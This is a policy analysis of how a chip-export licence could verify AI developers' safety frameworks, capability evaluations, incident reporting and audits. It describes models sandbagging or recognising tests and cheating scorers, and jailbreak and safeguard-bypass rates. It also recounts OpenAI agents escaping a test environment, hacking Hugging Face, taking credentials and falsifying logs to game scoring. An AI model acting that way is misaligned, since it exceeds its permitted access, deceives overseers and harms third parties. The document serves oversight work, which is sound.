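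The most serious weakness for licensing is that a company can raise its score by rewriting the document. Amazon scored 18% overall, with 0% for both board oversight and internal audit. If it added a passage on a board risk committee as good as Naver's and one on internal audit as good as Microsoft's, it would gain 3.5 points and pass the 20% mark. A company of Amazon's size may already have bodies it could describe this way, in which case only the text would change. METR's *Published company policies* also offers example frameworks the company could work from, though METR describes them as illustrations, not recommendations.

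Rewriting a framework to promise more is easy only if nobody enforces the new promises. Stelling and colleagues note that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. They suggest this may be because companies behind the frontier face less pressure to carry out their commitments and so can promise more freely. If that is right, an exporter should be wary of an impressive framework from a company that has never had a model near the framework's thresholds.

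### Will the company comply?

Stelling and colleagues say that documents may not reflect practice. A company that promises a lot and does little will score well, while one with strong safeguards will score badly if its framework is thin. They write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also think that current frameworks are more useful to companies for developing their own risk management than to outsiders for holding companies to account. A working document on an unsettled subject can reasonably use vague wording and leave safeguards for later, but a licence cannot.

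An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), focuses on compliance. It sets out seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. Two criteria cover whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and two cover whether outsiders can understand and scrutinise it. The other three cover how difficult the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff responsible have the power to do their jobs.

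These last questions are much closer to what an exporter wants to know, but a grader who has only the document would largely have to guess the answers. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, or they could grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. The third option is an audit, in which the grader sees confidential information and meets key staff. A workshop may bring the grades closer together, but only an audit would give graders much new evidence about the company.

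Alaga and colleagues published only sample grades to illustrate their rubric. They admit that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that some probably matter more than others, although the rubric weights them equally. SaferAI's narrower questions are easier for a second reader to check. An exporter could use SaferAI's questions to assess the framework and leave the rubric's questions about compliance to an auditor.

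### What a reading can establish

Reading a framework shows most conclusively what it leaves out. On security measures, for example, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scored 0%. The company may have excellent security, but its framework doesn't commit it to any particular measure.

An official can also spot vague wording by reading the framework, especially by comparing two versions. In February 2025 xAI's draft committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI research accelerating enough to cross a threshold, but its next version referred only to "historical rates". These comparisons show how much freedom each company gained, but not whether it had a good reason for the change.

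An official can also find contradictions, including some that a scorecard misses. G42 has four security levels, and the third is meant to resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal a model's weights. G42 describes the aim of the fourth and highest level in almost the same words, so it is unclear what that level would add. SaferAI still gave these aims 90%, the best score of any company on that criterion.

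Reading a framework cannot show whether a threshold is in the right place. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could define a threshold clearly but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or promise an audit and choose an auditor without the necessary expertise. Reading a framework also cannot show whether the company keeps its word. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and the framework it published the following month scored 75% for its promises to report publicly on risks.

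However, an official can use firm promises to work out which records to ask for. G42 promised to write an internal report on the capabilities of its most advanced models at least every six months, and to have an outside auditor check its compliance every year. If it began when it published the framework in February 2025, it should have produced at least three capability reports and had one audit by December 2026.

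## Checking dangerous-capability evaluations

A capability report like those G42 promised consists mostly of test results, and an official reading one has to judge how far to trust a reassuring result. For example, the sample clause on cyberattacks restricted any model that completed five or more of 20 tasks. Two companies could both report that a model had completed three tasks and was below the threshold, even if one had run the test in a way that would probably catch a dangerous model and the other in a way that would almost certainly miss it.

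### How a weak evaluation can look complete

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and with what skills and tools. For cyberattacks, the scenario might be a moderately skilled criminal gang trying to shut down a hospital's network. A company can make the scenario so narrow that the model looks harmless, for example by assuming that the attacker has one afternoon and can only ask the model written questions. The results could then be accurate for that scenario but leave out the threats that people worry about.

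Testers can't attack a real hospital, so they choose tasks to stand in for the attack. If the tasks leak, the developer can train its model to fail or refuse those particular tasks. Tasks also stop being informative once they become too easy, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did.

The easiest way to get a low score is to put little effort into elicitation. The testers might give the model one attempt at each task, a short time limit and no hacking tools. They might also test the public version, which refuses many dangerous requests, and count each refusal as a failure even though the model may be capable of the task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. They also cited research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid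 techniques meant to make open-weight models resist harmful changes. Testers therefore need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also try retraining the model as an attacker would.

The company may also test the wrong version of the model. Developers often keep training it until shortly before release, and a test on a copy from six weeks earlier will miss whatever the model learned in between. Both copies may have the same name, so nothing in the written results would look wrong.

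Scoring is hard because models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system that reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning detected many such cases. Counting them as successes may overstate the model's ability, but counting them as failures may understate it, since the result doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating.

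Next, the company compares the score with its capability threshold. If the threshold is the ability to shut down a national power grid unaided, a model that could cripple a hospital will fall well below it. A threshold can also be higher than the test can measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder reported that the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what METR could measure, because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

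Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the result. Even a thorough evaluation has no effect on a launch if it arrives a week afterwards, or if the person who receives it cannot delay the launch. Safeguards can also fail after a correct decision. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, says Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Testing the model once would not have found that gap, so an exporter should also ask for regular tests of the safeguards.

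### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model tries to break into a simulated network 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds about one time in seven.

To lower that bound to 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success, because the upper bound after *n* straight failures is roughly 3 divided by *n*. An attacker can usually try again after a failure. If the true success rate were 14%, 20 attempts would give the attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

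More attempts help only with the tasks that the testers chose. Running 20 tasks 15 times each gives 300 attempts, but little information about another task that resembles a real attack more closely. More attempts don't correct for poor elicitation either, because a model without the right tools may fail all 300 just as it would fail 20. Some evaluations also can't be repeated that often. If the test is whether novices can carry out a laboratory procedure with a model's help, each attempt may take a volunteer several weeks.

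Chance also affects a test with a pass mark. A model that can complete 30% of all tasks of a given kind should reach the threshold of five out of 20, but it will score four or fewer about 24% of the time. If the company runs five such tests with fresh tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score falls below the threshold rises to about 74%. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 25, the model would fall below the threshold on a single test only about 11% of the time. The exporter therefore needs to know how many tests the company ran as well as the score it reported.

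### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all depend on the model trying as hard in the test as it would elsewhere, which is now less safe to assume. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might show less ability than it has, or behave more cautiously than it would with a real user.

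This weakens evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability much more than evidence that it has one. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the simulation. Failure shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as limitations that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

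Testers can check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. This kind of review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing so. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about how it had built the model, and the answers made METR more confident in its results. But these checks depend on the developer answering truthfully and on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it reaches its answers. An exporter should therefore treat a passed evaluation as one piece of evidence, and compare it with what the company's staff get the model to do in their daily work.

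### What an exporter could request

Four kinds of record would help an exporter tell a serious evaluation from a weak one. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Request | Problems it could expose | Cost | What the company would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan dated before the results | Thresholds moved or tests dropped after a bad result | A few days of staff time | Which attacks it considers most likely |
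| Full logs of every attempt | Poor elicitation, refusals counted as failures, cheating, unreported tests | Little to supply, but weeks to read | Its tasks and methods, and possibly dangerous instructions |
| Rerun by outsiders on unseen tasks | Leaked tasks, poor elicitation, an outdated version of the model | New tasks, skilled testers and perhaps a delayed launch | What an unreleased model can do |
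| Records of who decided what, and when | Results that arrived after release, warnings that managers overruled | Little | Launch plans, internal disputes and evidence for a lawsuit |

The test plan offers the most benefit for the effort involved. A company worried about leaks can keep the plan and send the exporter only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. When the company later hands over the plan, the exporter can compute the code again to confirm that nobody has changed it. A fingerprint of the model's weights would similarly show whether the company released the version it tested, although an inspector would have to compute it on the company's own computers.

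Logs are difficult to fake convincingly in large numbers, but a company could leave some out. The exporter can reduce this risk by comparing the logs with the test plan and records of the computing power the tests used. Instead of reading every log, it could choose 50 attempts at random and ask a specialist whether a determined attacker would have given up at the same point.

Only rerunning an evaluation gives the exporter results that the company did not produce. Even an outside evaluation can be limited, as METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 in summer 2026 shows. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and could see its reasoning, but ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final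 text.

It would make sense for the exporter to ask every recipient for a test plan and decision records, and to rerun tests only for models that score close to a threshold or improve suspiciously little on their predecessors. A recipient would have good reason to resist sending anything beyond those documents to a foreign government, especially one whose own companies compete with it. Recipients would more readily accept testing by an independent laboratory that reported only its conclusions to the exporter, but the exporter would then have to trust the laboratory.

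### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The fullest public example of outside checking concerns a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's framework treats this as a danger because faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

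METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR thought the exercise was valuable but said its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Despite its access, METR judged in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and said it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked ways AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage.

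The next dispute was over how Anthropic reported the speed-up that AI gave its research. Its public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

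METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it understated the acceleration at the point where the difference mattered under the framework. An exporter with only the public version would have had no reason to ask further questions, and METR's correction appeared about 12 weeks later.

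On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work to study a single question at a cooperative company. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the project.

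METR used the unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal data on training and researchers' accounts, and did not ask to test the models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The assessment also shows why an exporter shouldn't rely on staff surveys. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

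Whether these findings put Anthropic over its threshold depends heavily on the method. METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score gave a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. The framework also compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, and a slow period before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A licence that used such a threshold would have to specify the benchmark, the baseline period and the calculation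 in advance.

The public cannot check much of the evidence behind dangerous-capability evaluations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

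Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its framework, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. As Brinsa recounts, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a government that can keep it secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress subpoena the full assessment. An exporter could make a subpoena unnecessary by making access to the unredacted version a licence term.

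The terms of a review also affect how much an exporter can infer from it. METR's review of another section of the August report relied entirely on the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, outsiders may see only the favourable ones. A licence should require the company to tell the exporter about every review it commissions, including those it blocks.

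In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive greater access, similar to an employee's. But Anthropic invited METR in and made an unusual amount of information available. A recipient that wanted only to keep its chips would have less reason to volunteer a private figure like the 1.97.

### Government testers

Governments can also run evaluations themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology department, has tested models before and after release since it began work in 2023. It tests for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and it tries to break developers' safeguards. In a report on trends published in December 2025, the institute said it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But getting past the safeguards against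 biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. An exporter could use a measure like this to compare safeguards without relying on a company's own description.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has had agreements since 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and warned that they had worked with limited time and resources. The companies took part voluntarily. Few people have the expertise, and some of them advise several governments. METR, for example, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

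The Center and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chips, are both part of the Commerce Department, so the Bureau could ask the Center to check a recipient's results. The Center would not always need the recipient's permission, because some models have weights that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published tests of three such models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

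This approach could work for Z.ai, Mistral and other recipients that publish their weights, and it would let the testers retrain a model and make as many attempts as their resources allow. But the testers would get the weights no earlier than the public, and the developer cannot recall copies once they have been downloaded. The exporter would have to use the licence to require access before release, allow enough time for the tests and ban publication of the weights until the tests are complete, so that the results arrive while a release can still be stopped.

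## Checking incident reports

Incident reporting is the hardest of the three requirements to check. An exporter can read a framework and rerun an evaluation, but it can't tell from a lack of incident reports whether a company is complying. A company that reports nothing for a year may have had no incidents, concealed several, or never set up the monitoring that would reveal them. Staff can also notice an incident without realising how serious it is, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

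A high number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a company that monitors its models closely will probably report more incidents than one that doesn't. An exporter that counted each report against the recipient would therefore favour companies that monitor less closely.

### Which events companies must report

The American Enterprise Institute notes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier AI. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to similar reporting.

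| Text | Events to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same | 72 hours after the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |
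| EU code, safety chapter | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; some violations of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The main near miss that a developer must report is a model deceiving it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

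New York's shorter deadline does little for events outside the definition. Illinois's framework duties closely follow those in the other two laws, so its incident rules may well have similar gaps.

The EU code covers more kinds of incident. A single death can require a report, and so can the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. Signatories also agree to look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, which makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know about one. But the underlying duty applies only to models on the European market. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in such use.

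Harm abroad is a particular problem for an exporter, because a recipient that does no business in California, New York, Illinois or the EU may have no duty to report to any of them, wherever the harm occurs. If it does report, it reports to a state or European office. California keeps these reports out of its public records, although it may share them with the federal government. An exporter therefore needs to write a reporting duty into the licence itself.

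### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet. AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

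The following dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
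| 5 July | A second alert led to a server that agents had taken over | Incident responders, who took it offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI found suspicious activity, connected it to the attack and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
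| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' role | The public |

OpenAI's announcement was quick if measured from 20 July, when it made the connection. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. But if the reporting period had started with the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in began. The on-call staff had already established that agents were using an improvised message board and moving around the network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

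The commentator Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its role because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. That is plausible, but the dates also fit OpenAI disclosing its role as soon as it understood what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate escape by another unreleased model the day before.

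The first announcement was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. The missed alert of 27 June became widely known with the technical report on 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An exporter should expect a first report to be partly wrong and require updates on fixed dates.

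California said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definitions, this is probably because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is a closer call, because some agents falsified parts of their own records during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would still have had to find that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

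Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The break-in would have been more likely to qualify under SB 1047's wording. In August, OpenAI called for the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

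European law might not have required a report either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never on the market. The duty might still have covered GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, if that model was on the market in Europe.

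A licence could avoid these gaps if it defined an incident by what the model did rather than how many people it hurt. The company would have to report any model, released or not, that entered another organisation's systems without permission, escaped the limits of a test or disabled its monitoring. It would also have to report any theft of model weights. Reports of incidents that affected outsiders could be due within 72 hours of the first alert that staff confirmed, and incidents contained within the company could go in a monthly list. Under these terms, the alert of 27 June would have appeared in a list at the start of July. The exporter would probably not have acted on it in time to stop the break-in, but would have had a dated record of what OpenAI knew.

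### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited METR to examine its agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first said the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it, often because they had been given impossible tasks. This matters to an exporter deciding what a company should fix, because protecting the answers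 better would not remove the reason for the attack.

The investigation is much less informative about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the escapes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not assess whether OpenAI should have recognised and reported the problem earlier, which is what an exporter checking compliance with a reporting duty would most want to know. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

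### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets a court penalise a business practice that breaks another law, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case, though the state does not need it to sue.

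The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged practices.

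The state and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report says the company detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. Internal logs and messages between the companies should show which account is correct. Even if the technical report is right, OpenAI noticed three days after Hugging Face had published news of the attack.

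*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the break-in one of "80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "losing control", which could include many harmless episodes, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have. Still, it suggests that only a small share of the incidents a company knows about become public. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

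OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone reports that he said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since the break-in, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. No court has ruled on the allegations.

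### How an exporter could check

The exporter could start with victims' reports, because the recipient does not control them. It could collect public reports of attacks by AI agents and ask each recipient to search its logs for activity on the same dates. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and by 20 July an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had an entry titled *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). Asking the leading developers about the attack on 16 July might have helped OpenAI discover its connection a few days sooner. Security firms could add attacks that victims have not made public. But none of these sources would reveal an incident that stayed inside the recipient company, such as the one on 27 June.

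Internal records can reveal those incidents. The exporter could ask for a list of security alerts with each alert's time, reviewer and reason for closure, then investigate a random sample. The entry for 27 June would have shown that OpenAI's detection worked and that its staff underestimated what they had found.

Logs are less reliable when the AI agent under investigation has access to them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. According to The Next Web, agents also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A licence should therefore require a second copy of the logs on a system the agents cannot access.

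Employees may know about incidents that never appear in an alert list. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the authorities, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who came across the agents' message board while fixing something else might not have qualified for protection. The licence could cover all employees and contractors and make retaliation a violation. It could not protect a foreign employee from prosecution at home for giving company secrets to the United States, so the exporter would also need an agreement with the recipient's government.

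The exporter could also plant test incidents, with the agreement of a few senior executives. For example, a contractor could, without telling the security team, run a harmless program that imitates an AI agent escaping from a test. The exporter would see whether staff noticed it, recognised it as reportable and reported it on time. This is probably the most direct way to distinguish a company with no incidents from one that fails to detect them. The test would reveal little about deliberate concealment, because executives who know about it have good reason to let the report through. Even if a company reported all ten planted incidents, it could still be missing up to about a quarter of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

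Finally, the exporter could compare the recipient with similar companies. Suppose comparable companies average three reportable incidents a year and incidents happen independently. The chance that a company with the same true rate has none in a given year is e⁻³, or about 5%. Among 20 such companies, you would expect about one to have no incidents that year by luck alone. Two years without any would be much more suspicious, because the chance of that is only about 0.25%.

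The chance that a silent company is honest depends on how common concealment is, as well as on the 5% chance that an honest company has no incidents to report. If one company in ten conceals everything and the rest report fully, then out of 1,000 companies, about 100 concealers and 45 honest companies would be silent. About 69% of the silent companies would be concealers. If honest companies averaged only one incident a year, about 331 of them would have none to report, and the share of concealers would fall to 23%.

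The check therefore depends heavily on the comparison rate, and nobody has a good one yet. A company running thousands of agents will have more incidents than one running a few dozen, so the exporter should compare incidents per million hours of agent activity rather than per company. Incidents also come in clusters, because one faulty test environment can cause many in a month and none once the company fixes it. This makes a year without reports more likely than the simple formula implies. An unusually low rate justifies inspecting the logs or planting a test incident, but not a penalty.

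### Whether the condition would punish honesty

A company that could lose its next chips by admitting an incident would have a strong reason not to admit incidents or look for them. Companies' reluctance also affects outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement in drafting and redacting their report, although they stand by its conclusions.

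The usual reply is to penalise late, missing or false reports and leave timely ones unpunished. The penalty has to be large enough to offset the chance that concealment goes undetected. If the exporter would discover one in five concealed incidents, a company that cares only about cost will report when the penalty for concealment is more than five times the cost of reporting. Losing later tranches of chips could cost that much. But the exporter does not control some of the costs of reporting, such as lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI reportedly gave California's attorney general a figure of more than 80 incidents, and the state soon used it in its case against the company.

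The best-known evidence that protecting people who report incidents can increase reporting comes from civil aviation. In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, created a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots did not trust the agency because it could suspend their licences, so it had NASA run the programme from 1976.

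NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. A pilot who files one within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The programme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that reporting improves safety, because flying also became safer for many other reasons. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, so they would not give an exporter the comparison rate it needs.

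Aviation rules mainly protect individuals who report mistakes and near misses. Airlines must still notify accident investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. An exporter could do the same by requiring reports of incidents that affect outsiders and offering a confidential channel for near misses, run by a body with no say over licences. Anonymity would be harder to maintain than in aviation, because there are only a dozen or so leading AI developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A detailed account of an escape might identify the company even without its name.

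Protection for reporting an incident also must not excuse its cause. If a company reported on time that a model had escaped because managers ignored a safeguard in its framework, the exporter could waive any penalty for the incident and still require the company to restore the safeguard. A second escape for the same reason would violate the framework, even if the company reported it promptly. If the reporting deadline ran from when executives accepted that an incident had occurred, a company could keep its protection by withholding bad news from them. Counting from the first alert that staff confirm removes that advantage, provided the licence also sets a minimum standard for monitoring.

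## Auditing practice inside the company

The framework, test results and incident reports that an exporter reads are mostly written by the recipient. An audit lets someone compare them with how people in the company work. The exporter needs an audit that a company would usually pass if it follows its framework in practice and usually fail if it complies only on paper.

### What a passed check is worth

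A check is informative only if companies with real practice pass it at a different rate from those with paper compliance. Suppose the exporter thinks a recipient is equally likely to be either kind, and starts by reviewing its policies, procedures and organisation chart. Suppose also that 95% of companies with real practice would pass this review, along with 80% of those with paper compliance, because they are good at producing documents. If 100 companies of each kind were reviewed, 175 would pass, and 95 of those would have real practice. A pass would therefore raise the exporter's estimate that the recipient has real practice only from 50% to 54%.

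An auditor could arrive unannounced and ask for the records that the framework should have produced over the past six months. If 90% of companies that actually follow their framework would pass, and only 20% of the others would, a pass raises the probability that a company follows its framework from 50% to 82%.

| Checks passed | Companies with real practice that pass | Companies with paper compliance that pass | Probability of real practice after a pass |
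|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Unannounced record check | 90% | 20% | 82% |
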